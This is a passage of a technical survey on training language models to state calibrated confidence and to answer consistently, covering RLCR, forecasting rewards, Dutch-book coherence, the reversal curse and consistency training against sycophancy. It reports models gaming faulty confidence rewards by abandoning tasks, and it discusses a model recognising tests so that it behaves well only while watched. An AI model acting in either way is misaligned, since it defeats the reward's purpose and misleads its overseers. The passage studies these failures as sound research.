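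*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trains models to state their confidence in their reasoning as well as in their answer. The reward penalises a gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. Lee and Lee trained models on mathematics and tested them on six datasets of other kinds. For Qwen2.5 7B, expected calibration error on those datasets was 0.50 after correctness-only training, 0.20 after RLCR and 0.16 after RL-ARC. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 0.48, 0.22 and 0.17.

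The extra penalties have a side effect that may explain part of this gain: they make honest confidence slightly worse than understatement. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and the answer's chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is highest when the model states

$$c = \frac{p}{1 + p(1-p)}.$$

The reward favours stating a confidence below the true chance of being correct, such as 40% for an answer with a 50% chance. Models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so this will bring many of them closer to the truth, but it could make a model that was already well calibrated underconfident.

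Lee and Lee also trained their own RLCR models, which makes their study a useful check on Damani and colleagues' results. After training on HotpotQA, their RLCR model had an ECE of 0.07 on similar questions and 0.20 on other datasets, close to the 0.03 and 0.21 in the original study. But its AUROC was only 0.57 in both cases, compared with 0.69 and 0.68 in the original. The other datasets were not the same six that Damani and colleagues used, which may explain some of that difference. RLCR again reduced overconfidence, but its ability to identify individual errors on unfamiliar questions looks less certain.

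The rerun also suggests that calibration training can reduce accuracy. On a Llama 8B model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, RLCR reached 52.1% on mathematics, compared with 59.5% for correctness-only training. RL-ARC narrowed the gap, reaching 56.7%.

### Models that exploit a faulty reward

The theorems about gaming predict what a perfect optimiser would do. Tan and colleagues tested whether a model learns to exploit the same loopholes in practice. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on several datasets with different rewards and sorted the test questions by difficulty. The table shows accuracy on the hardest group in three of the datasets. The HotpotQA questions had some of their evidence removed.

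| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 32% | 42% | 21% |
| Correctness plus log score | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier score | 32% | 0% | 10% |
| RLCR | 31% | 40% | 20% |
| $f = c$, $g = c + \ln(1-c)$ | 32% | 29% | 19% |

On DeepMath, both faulty rewards led the model to abandon the task, even on the easy questions, but on HotpotQA the proportional loss was largest on the hardest questions. Some of the model's responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

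On BigMath, the same rewards did little or no harm. Doubling the Brier score gives a deliberate error a higher expected reward than a genuine attempt whenever the chance of being right is below one half. Many of the hard BigMath questions must have met that condition, but training did not lead the model to make deliberate errors. A developer who tested the reward only on BigMath would have concluded that it was safe.

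The reward in the last row satisfies every condition for resisting gaming, yet accuracy on DeepMath fell from 42% to 29% on the hardest questions and from 53% to 33% on the easiest. A reward with the right optimum can still be hard to optimise. This reward's penalty for a confident wrong answer has no limit, which may make training less stable, but the experiments don't isolate the cause.

### Forecasting uncertain events

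Unlike an arithmetic answer, which is already right or wrong when the model states its confidence, a football match in progress could still go either way. Even a perfect forecaster can only give a probability, and the result is a noisy guide for training. Suppose the home team has a 70% chance of winning. A forecast of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and a forecast of 80% has one of 0.22. Training is meant to reward that 0.01 improvement, but the 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the team wins and 0.49 if it loses, a difference forty times as large.

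Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, studied calibration training with win probabilities during American football games. Rewarding each forecast according to who won the game failed, because single results are noisy and because the training corrupted the model's written reasoning. They replaced the result of the game with the share of past games that teams won from a similar position. If that share is 70%, an 80% forecast is penalised for a ten-point error whoever wins. They also kept the reward from changing the reasoning, either by having the model forecast without reasoning first or by applying the training signal only to the forecast.

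After training, the 7-billion-parameter model matched the betting market's calibration and was better calibrated than a leading general model that had no special training. But its Brier score was only equal to that model's, and to that of a simple statistical estimator built from a table of past results. The method also requires many comparable past cases, which are available for football but not for most political or scientific questions.

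Other groups have succeeded with single outcomes. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trained Qwen3 32B on real events, hiding information from after the forecast date, and rewarded it with a proper scoring rule once the outcome was known. The model's Brier score improved by 27% and its calibration error halved. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), an ensemble of seven training runs reached a Brier score of 0.190 on recent yes-or-no questions, where always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. Its training set had 10,000 real questions and 90,000 synthetic ones. Noise is more likely to cancel out over a large, varied set of questions, and when seven runs are averaged. Singh and colleagues' failure therefore doesn't show that single outcomes are useless as a reward.

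The choice of scoring rule may matter more in forecasting than the theory suggests. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five proper rules that have the same optimum but can give different learning signals before a model reaches it. For an event that happens, raising the forecast from 2% to 4% improves the log score about 18 times as much as raising it from 50% to 52%, but improves the Brier score only about twice as much. The log score therefore pushes a model much harder to avoid very low forecasts for events that might occur.

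Good results on past questions don't guarantee useful forecasts. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that one of these trained models has not yet been tested in expert tournaments or in trading with real money.

### Several answers with probabilities

A single confidence score doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided among other answers. If a model gives one diagnosis a 40% chance, a doctor will want to know what the other possibilities are. Sampling the model again may reveal them, but its confidences in the different answers can add up to more than 100%, even though at most one answer can be right. Damani and colleagues sampled their RLCR model repeatedly and added up its average confidence in each distinct answer. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded 100% on unfamiliar datasets.

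In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to give three different answers in one response, each with a probability. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average of the three Brier scores. When a question has only one right answer, the probabilities must add up to no more than 100%.

On a set of medical cases where several diagnoses could be acceptable, training a model to list several answers in one response raised the score for finding correct diagnoses from 0.65 to 0.77, compared with sampling an ordinary RLCR model three times. Total length fell from 1,378 tokens to 510 because the model didn't have to repeat its reasoning. But the diagnosis it listed first was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model, so the single-answer model is better for someone who will act on one answer.

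On the medical cases, the top answer was about equally well calibrated under both methods, with an ECE of 0.01 for the new method and 0.02 for ordinary RLCR. On HotpotQA questions with missing evidence, the new method's calibration was much worse, with an ECE of 0.31 compared with 0.13 for RLCR. The model tended to make its three probabilities add up to 100%, even though the right answer was among the three in fewer than 30% of cases. The reward would have favoured leaving most of the probability unassigned, but training never led the model to do so. On programming problems, the new method raised the share of first programs that passed their tests from 27% to 48% and lowered ECE from 0.53 to 0.37, which is still poor.

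### What trained confidence tracks

Calibration training usually works best on data similar to its training data, so it is unclear what the model has learned to detect. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined this with ten small open models. They used multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic because the probabilities a model assigns to the options show exactly how it would answer.

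For each question they calculated two quantities. Accuracy was the probability that the model gave to the right option. Output consistency measured how concentrated the probabilities were, whichever option they favoured:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

where $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities. It is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. The researchers then trained each model, with a small add-on that reads its internal state, to predict its accuracy before answering. The test questions came from different topics than the training questions.

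Before training, the percentages that the models wrote had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73. Part of this increase may come from reading confidence directly from the network instead of asking for a written number. On medical questions, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5 9B, correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On arithmetic, they correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

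Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The arithmetic test questions were very similar to those in training, while the medical ones came from different specialties from those in training. After training on arithmetic, models' predictions still tracked accuracy on other arithmetic questions, but they tracked consistency on science and medical questions. Across more than 38,000 test questions, predictions tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to those in training.

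The models appear to have learned both to gauge how settled their own answer is and to recognize the kinds of question they tend to get right. The first ability developed early in training and transferred to new subjects, while the second developed later and applied only to similar questions. When the researchers read the prediction from the middle of the network instead of the end, the first ability remained but the second largely disappeared.

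Consistency, the first of these signals, doesn't reveal errors that a model makes confidently and repeatedly. Suppose a question has four options and the model gives 97% to one of them and 1% to each of the others. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong, but its consistency is 0.88 either way. In the medical test, the predicted accuracy was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. It also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although the model did worse than that on many questions.

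A proper scoring rule doesn't remove this problem. A model might give completely consistent answers to 100 unfamiliar questions and get 90 right. If nothing inside the model distinguishes the ten errors, the best it can do is state 90% confidence in all 100 answers. It is then perfectly calibrated and earns the highest reward available to it, but its errors get the same confidence as its right answers. Training on those questions would reveal the errors, but only where a developer already has the answers.

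Asking a model the same question again doesn't reliably reveal a mistake, because the model may repeat it. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found this on 100 trivia questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. One model made nine errors, and in four of them all three extra samples agreed with the wrong answer. The same happened in two of another model's eight errors. These counts are tiny, but they show why agreement between samples doesn't reliably reveal a misconception the model has learned from its training text.

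Yax and colleagues studied small models that answered without reasoning. After training, the models could predict their accuracy but could no longer answer the questions. In RLCR, the model states its confidence after a written analysis, which could expose a mistake that the first impression missed. These experiments did not test whether this makes stable errors detectable. The low AUROC in Lee and Lee's rerun is consistent with the same limit.

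### Where leading models stand

General-purpose models have become reasonably good at stating their confidence on some tests. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a given day. The others tested spatial reasoning, precise calculation and recall of exact words from well-known books.

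| Respondent | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Random guess at 25% confidence | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting honest confidence in those guesses. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was one of Google's newest, so calibration does not always improve with each release. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident in all four categories, unlike most of the small models in the training experiments.

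ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right, so simply stating 82.7% every time would have earned it about 0.143. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, got 70.5% right. The same policy would have earned that person about 0.208. The volunteer's confidence therefore did more to separate right answers from wrong ones, and the similar final scores hide this. One person is also a thin basis for a comparison with humans.

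These scores describe the models' behaviour but don't show which training objective produced it, so they aren't evidence that RLCR or any similar reward works.

Performance on one test is also a poor guide to performance on another. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to judge which answer came from a teenage author. Gemini 3.1 Pro, joint best on ConfidenceBench, was more confident when it was wrong, as were Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o. Claude Fable 5's confidence rose with correctness, but the correlation was only 0.12. DeepSeek V4 gave almost every answer a confidence near 88%. The stated percentage was a better clue to which model had given it than to whether the answer was right. The task is narrow and models can't be expected to do it well, but a well-calibrated model would have reflected that difficulty in its confidence.

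Stated confidence matters most when models often give wrong answers, as they still did on hard factual questions in early 2026. Error rates on SimpleQA can be calculated from the results of Kalai and colleagues by taking accuracy and subtracting the score with a one-point penalty for wrong answers. The rates were about 28% for Gemini 3 Pro, 30% for Claude Opus 4.5, 44% for GPT-5 and 47% for Grok 4. Claude Opus 4.5 had the fewest right answers of the four, but it declined about a third of the questions and so made far fewer errors than GPT-5 or Grok 4.

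## What consistency means and why separate answers can conflict

Consistency is whether a model's answers agree with one another. Calibration measures only whether its confidence matches its accuracy, averaged over many questions, so a calibrated model can still contradict itself. For example, a model that states its average accuracy, say 70%, as its confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated. But if it answers "Paris" to a question one day and "Rome" the next, it has given 70% to each of two answers that can't both be right. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses a constant predictor like this one to argue that calibration is not enough.

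### Five kinds of consistency

Researchers use the word for several properties, and a model can have one of them without the others.

| Kind | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Questions with the same meaning get the same answer | "Who wrote *Emma*?" gets Austen, but "*Emma* is a novel by whom?" gets Brontë |
| Logic | The model accepts what its other answers imply | It agrees that whales are mammals and that all mammals breathe air, but denies that whales breathe air |
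| Probability | Probabilities of related events obey the laws of probability | Rain has a 60% chance and no rain has 55% |
| Self-description | The model's account of its behaviour matches what it does | It says that it refuses to write phishing emails, then writes one |
| Conversation | An answer stays the same until there is a reason to change it | It drops a correct answer because the user asks "Are you sure?" |

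Matta and colleagues tested whether a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model's confidence was consistent across reworded and logically related questions. They sampled 16 answers to each question and measured confidence as the share that agreed. Rewording a question changed this confidence by an average of 16 percentage points. They also asked two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where Marie Curie was born?" A model should be at least as confident when asked for the capital of Poland, because that question leaves out a step. On 31% of the questions, the model was less confident about the shorter version. With only 16 samples, some of these reversals must be noise, but the researchers report that many were large.

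Consistency in self-description differs from the other kinds because training can fix a failure by changing either the description or the behavior. *Self-CTRL* (2026) scores a model highly when the rule it states predicts its response. If a model says it would refuse a request but then complies, training can raise the score equally by making it refuse or by making it say that it would comply.

### Betting against a model

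Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.60 and no rain a probability of 0.55. If each probability is the price in dollars at which the model will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, a bettor can sell it both tickets for $1.15. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the model loses $0.15 whether or not it rains. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, the bettor could profit by buying both tickets instead.

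A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a set of probabilities allows no Dutch book exactly when it is coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn this theorem into a measure of incoherence, the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit staked:

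$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\; \min_j \;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for event $i$, $b_i$ is the number of tickets the bettor buys (negative for tickets sold), and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise. In the rain example, the bettor sells half a ticket of each kind and makes a profit of 0.075. This profit equals the size of the smallest correction that makes the probabilities coherent, which lowers each by 0.075, to 0.525 and 0.475.

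The correction makes the forecast slightly more accurate whether or not it rains. The sum of its two Brier scores falls from 0.463 to 0.451 if it rains, and from 0.563 to 0.551 if it stays dry. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends an older proof that such a correction always lowers the Brier score. However, the gain is only about 0.011, and a forecast of 0.525 may still be far from the best one available.

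Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 14 related events involving the next day's return on a stock, such as the return falling inside or outside a certain range. Each question went to a separate session. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, although the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

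Even GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence rose sharply when the prompt included a note that the user felt optimistic or had a hunch that the probability was around 70%. It also rose with questions that linked two stocks or several days. But when the researchers put all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. The model could make its answers fit together when it gave them together, so the incoherence came from answering them separately.

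Like calibration, measured consistency depends on which of a model's probabilities researchers use. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1. Their sum was off by 0.29 on average when the probabilities were read from the first token of the answer, and by 0.12 when the model stated them. For Jev, a commercial model whose developer describes its training as reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, the error was only 0.06. But when Jev was asked about three mutually exclusive labels one at a time, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, when they should total at most 1. Training for calibration may help with coherence, but it evidently doesn't guarantee it. The paper also cites a study in which GPT-5 was almost perfectly coherent about events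 and their negations, so the simplest checks may no longer reveal much about the strongest models.

### Consistency is neither truth nor a majority vote

Consistent answers can be false. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, yet nobody can make a Dutch book against that forecaster. Consistent answers can also be useless. A model that gives each of three labels a probability of 1/3, whatever the text, passes every check that Li and colleagues propose. But an inconsistency proves that something is wrong without needing an answer key, which makes these checks attractive for questions nobody can yet answer.

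The literature also uses "self-consistency" to mean sampling many answers to one question and keeping the most common. This often improves accuracy, but it doesn't change the model or compare answers to different questions. A model could answer yes in all 20 samples when asked whether the Nile is longer than the Amazon, and yes in all 20 when asked whether the Amazon is longer than the Nile. Majority voting would then return two contradictory answers. Sampling also helps little when the answers rarely vary. Andrews and Sarkar averaged up to five runs of GPT-OSS-120B, but its forecasts barely improved because 95% of its answers were identical in all five.

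### Why predicting text need not make answers agree

The cross-entropy loss scores each next-token prediction separately, and no term in it compares a model's predictions in two different contexts. If the model's answers in those contexts agree, it is because the writers of the corpus agreed or because the network generalised from one context to the other.

Dragonevskiy proves that even an ideal predictor can give conflicting probabilities for the same claim when writers disagree. Suppose half the writers in a corpus assert a claim and half deny it. Those who assert it write formally 80% of the time, and those who deny it do so 20% of the time. The claim then follows a formal question with probability 0.8 and an informal one with probability 0.2, and a perfect model of the corpus reproduces both figures. A bettor who buys a ticket on the claim at 0.2 and sells one at 0.8 makes 0.6 whether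 or not the claim is true. More data and larger networks don't remove the conflict, because they only bring a model closer to these probabilities.

In the corpus, a formal style is evidence about what the author believes, so one can object that the model has made no mistake. Dragonevskiy agrees, but points out that the style of a user's question is no evidence about the claim itself. *Are language models rational?* (2024) considers two broader doubts about demanding coherence, that a model that properly captures incoherent data should itself be incoherent, and that probabilities of tokens are not probabilities of propositions. It nevertheless concludes that coherence norms apply to some language models but not others. Someone who acts on a model's incoherent probabilities can lose money whether or not the norms apply to that model.

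Dragonevskiy also concludes, too strongly, that only a training term that compares contexts can close the gap. Developers could train the model to give the same answer after formal and informal questions by using ordinary cross-entropy on each, but they would have to decide what that answer should be and supply it in every relevant context.

### The reversal curse

The best-known failure of generalisation between contexts is the reversal curse, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) described in *The Reversal Curse*. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", rewording each fact 30 times but always putting the description first. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, then named the person from the description 96.7% of the time, but produced the description from the name 0.1% of the time. After training with names first,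 it never named the person from the description, and the right name was no more probable than a random one.

The loss explains why. In a sentence that begins with a name, the model predicts the description from the name. Training therefore raises

$$P(\text{description} \mid \text{name}), \quad \text{while the reversed question needs} \quad P(\text{name} \mid \text{description}).$$

Bayes' rule relates the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A, but nothing makes the network compute one from the other. Models can reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, so the problem isn't an inability to reason. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) found that Gemini 1.5 Flash had near-zero accuracy on reversals after training on the facts, but near-perfect accuracy when all the facts were in its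 prompt.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested the explanation with training methods that hide parts of a sentence and have the model restore them. Models trained this way could answer reversed questions, but only if training sometimes hid the entity that the reversed question asks for. When training never hid that entity, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where this was tested. Even in the successful models, the internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart. The models seem to have learned two facts instead of one that works in both directions.

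For real facts, the failure seems to have become milder. In the original study, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parents it had named, it could identify the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not her son. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 newer models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as known only if a model could answer questions about it in both directions. Without reasoning first, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro passed this test on 67–75% of the facts, though these were not the facts in the GPT-4 test. Models still did worse on reversed questions than on ones that followed the order of the source text. When they reasoned first, they recalled many of the facts they had missed, with especially large gains on reversed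 questions.

The gap disappeared in multiple-choice tests, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that models hold the reversed fact but can't retrieve it. A simpler possibility is that when the right name is among the options, a model can start from that name and recall the fact in the direction it learned.

Better coverage in the training data may explain much of the improvement, because well-known facts appear in many texts, often in both orders. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that next-token prediction now generalises in both directions. When Coda-Forno and colleagues controlled the order in which facts appeared, the more recent Gemma 3 4B still had near-zero accuracy on reversals after ordinary next-token training. Lampinen and colleagues found some success when the reversed fact belonged to a larger set of related facts, and much more when they added reversals and other inferences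 written by a model to the training data.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) cautions that not every sentence has a valid reverse. "Tulips are flowers" doesn't imply that flowers are tulips. When the reverse does follow, a model that replies "I don't know" to the reversed question has missed a consequence of what it learned, but it hasn't contradicted itself.

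### Scoring several answers together

Pres and colleagues propose a general way to write down such requirements. Their consistency function $\phi$ takes several inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ together with the model's answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and returns one score. In its simplest form, it combines a relation $R$ between the inputs with a relation $S$ between the answers:

$$\phi(x_{1:n}, y_{1:n}) = \mathbb{1}\big[R(x_{1:n}) \rightarrow S(y_{1:n})\big] - 1$$

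The score is −1 if $R$ holds between the inputs but $S$ does not hold between the answers, and 0 otherwise. For sycophancy, $R$ holds when two prompts contain the same question but reveal different user opinions, and $S$ holds when the two answers mean the same thing. For negation, $R$ holds when two statements contradict each other, and $S$ holds when the model's verdicts on them also contradict each other.

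They then describe three ways to combine $\phi$ with an ordinary training objective $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. A hard constraint allows only models that are always consistent:

$$\max_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\phi] = 0.$$

Gradient training can't easily enforce this, so in practice a program discards inconsistent answers as the model produces them. An added penalty is easier to train, for example by using $\phi$ as a reward in reinforcement learning. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts:

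$$\max_\theta \big[\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]\big].$$

Projection looks for the closest distribution $q$ in the set $Q$ of consistent ones and moves the model $p_\theta$ towards it:

$$\max_\theta \big[\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \min_{q \in Q} \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)\big].$$

(The paper has a plus sign before the divergence, which would push the model away from $q$.) The usual approximation is to sample sets of answers, keep the consistent ones, and train the model to imitate them.

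In the rain example, suppose the model says yes to "Will it rain?" with probability 0.60 and yes to "Will it stay dry?" with probability 0.55, in separate sessions. The two answers are consistent 49% of the time. Among the consistent pairs, 55% predict rain and 45% predict dry weather. After learning to imitate those pairs, the model says yes to the two questions with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. These sum to 1, so they are coherent and no bettor can use them to guarantee a profit.

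The sampled answers still conflict about half the time because the model draws each one separately. Repeating the procedure raises the probability of rain to 0.60, 0.69, 0.84 and then 0.96. The answers now almost always agree, but the model is nearly certain of rain without having learned anything about the weather. Coherent probabilities and matching samples are therefore different goals. Rewarding matching samples can also destroy semantic calibration, which depends on a model's answers varying when it is unsure.

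### Can a reward for single answers do the same?

A model that always gives the right answer is consistent, so where the right answer is known, rewarding correctness is enough in principle, though training may need examples in every relevant context. Pres and colleagues therefore overstate the case for such questions when they argue that many of these properties can't be specified one answer at a time.

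The argument for checking consistency is much stronger when several answers are acceptable. Suppose a user asks a model to mark an essay out of ten, and it gives 8 when the user claims to have written the essay and 6 when the user attributes it to a rival. Either mark might be defensible, so a grader who sees only one has no reason to object. The flattery is visible only when the two marks are compared. Similarly, no one can check a model's description of itself without looking at the behaviour it describes.

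Calibration also fits the framework, as agreement between a model's stated confidence and its success rate over repeated attempts, but scoring it requires correct answers from outside the model. Most consistency objectives don't require them, and *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines consistency training partly by its lack of labelled targets. Training this way saves the work of labelling, but the objective doesn't reward true answers over false ones.

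### Objections to training for consistency

The framework may only shift the difficulty to choosing the relations and collecting the related inputs, which someone still has to do. Pres and colleagues reply that judging whether two answers are consistent is easier than writing the right answer, and that language models can do much of the judging. Their reply is convincing for negation and paraphrase, but less so for sycophancy, where the judge must decide whether something the user said was an irrelevant opinion or useful information.

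A model could also satisfy many consistency functions by being evasive, since it never contradicts itself if it answers every question with "It depends". Pres and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and recommend training for helpfulness at the same time or penalising movement away from the original model. Half of Dragonevskiy's initial training runs against incoherence did end in uninformative answers.

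Sometimes the answer ought to change with the context. A doctor and a child who ask about the same drug need different replies, and users with different values may too. The framework can express this by requiring similar answers within a group and allowing different ones between groups. Pres and colleagues say they don't want perfectly consistent models, and that it remains an open question when consistency becomes harmful rigidity. Their formalism can express any policy on when answers should differ, but it doesn't determine which policy is right.

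Another reason for doubt is that larger general-purpose networks have often overtaken networks with symmetries and other constraints built in by hand. Pres and colleagues answer that their constraints apply to a model's behaviour, not its architecture. They add that developers are running out of easily obtained text while these failures persist. The evidence on scale is mixed. Newer models seem to have a smaller reversal gap, and GPT-5 handles negation well, but scale can't remove the conflict in Dragonevskiy's example, where the inconsistent model is already the ideal predictor.

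The last objection concerns safety. A network may represent what kind of system it is and how it tends to act, because this may be the most compact way to behave consistently and describe its behaviour accurately. Such a self-model could help it recognise when developers are testing it, and a model with harmful goals could use that to behave well only during tests. Pres and colleagues don't consider this objection decisive. They argue that consistent models are easier to audit, and that a model trained to describe itself faithfully might report that it intends to deceive. Their reply depends on how widely the training compares descriptions with behaviour. A model that describes itself as honest and acts honestly in every tested situation gets a perfect score, even if it behaves differently elsewhere.

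## Training models to answer consistently, and what it can entrench

A model may answer a question correctly but switch to a wrong answer when the user suggests one. Developers can correct this without knowing the right answer by training the model to give the same response with the suggestion as it gave without it.

Chua, Rees and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, BCT, in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024). They ask the model a multiple-choice question and save its reasoning and answer. Then they add a misleading cue to the question, such as a remark by the user that the answer is probably B, and train the model to produce the saved response anyway. They pick the suggested option at random, so it is sometimes right, and the model learns to ignore the suggestion rather than contradict it.

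With $p_0$ for the original model and $p_\theta$ for the model in training, the loss is

$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_0(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{cue}})\big].$$

This is again the cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the trained model gives the question with the cue the same distribution of responses that the original model gave the clean question. The ideal trained model therefore keeps the original model's mistakes, but also its uncertainty. If the original model chose A in 70% of samples, the ideal trained model does too. A reward for matching samples would instead push the 70% towards 100%, as in the rain example.

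### Results for misleading cues

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 such pairs, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions and the same model's answers to them. They trained a control model on its own answers to questions without cues. The table shows how much more often each model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pointed towards it. For the "Are you sure?" and option-order tests, it instead shows how often the model changed its answer.

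| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Flawed argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of eight cues not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue by 86% and the effects of the other eight by an average of 37%. The control reduced them by 28% and 12%, so some of the benefit came from further training on the model's own answers. The effect of option order hardly fell, and BCT can't address it directly because every version of the question must list its options in some order.

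The benefit didn't extend to reworded questions. When the researchers asked each question in ten ways, the answers varied slightly more after training than before, for both BCT and the control. A model can therefore learn to ignore a user's suggestions without learning to answer equivalent questions consistently.

BCT also reduced errors that a grader who didn't know the subject might miss when checking responses one at a time. On a sample of MMLU questions, 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses to prompts with cues gave a coherent argument for the wrong answer that the cue favoured, compared with 15.1% after training.

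Accuracy on clean questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, but it fell just as much in the control, so the cues did not cause the drop. Accuracy fell more, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistakes, presumably because the model had learned to discount what users wrote even when the task depended on it.

### Matching internal states

Language models process text in layers, and each layer adds its results to a running internal state for every token. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained this state directly. Their method, activation consistency training (ACT), minimises the squared distance between the states that a prompt produces with and without the cue:

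$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\Big[\big\|h^{\theta}_{t,\ell}(x_{\text{cue}}) - h^{0}_{t,\ell}(x_{\text{clean}})\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here $h_{t,\ell}$ is the state at token $t$ and layer $\ell$, and the superscript 0 marks the original model, whose states are fixed targets. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. If a user writes "I like answer A, but what do you think?" before a question, the shared part is the question. The loss doesn't involve the model's response.

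Before training, the researchers tested whether matching internal states could help the model resist cues. They ran Gemma 2 2B on prompts with a cue, but overwrote its internal states with those from the clean prompts. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Training with ACT raised the figure to only 64%, less than half the improvement that overwriting had shown was possible.

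The table compares both methods on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer, and on the same MMLU questions without a suggestion.

| Model | Avoided the suggestion: before | BCT | ACT | MMLU accuracy: before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
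| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

The four Gemma models gained roughly 10 to 15 percentage points, usually with no loss of accuracy. Gemini already resisted most suggestions and gained much less. ACT was a poor trade-off for that model, lowering accuracy by 2.5 points for an improvement of 0.7.

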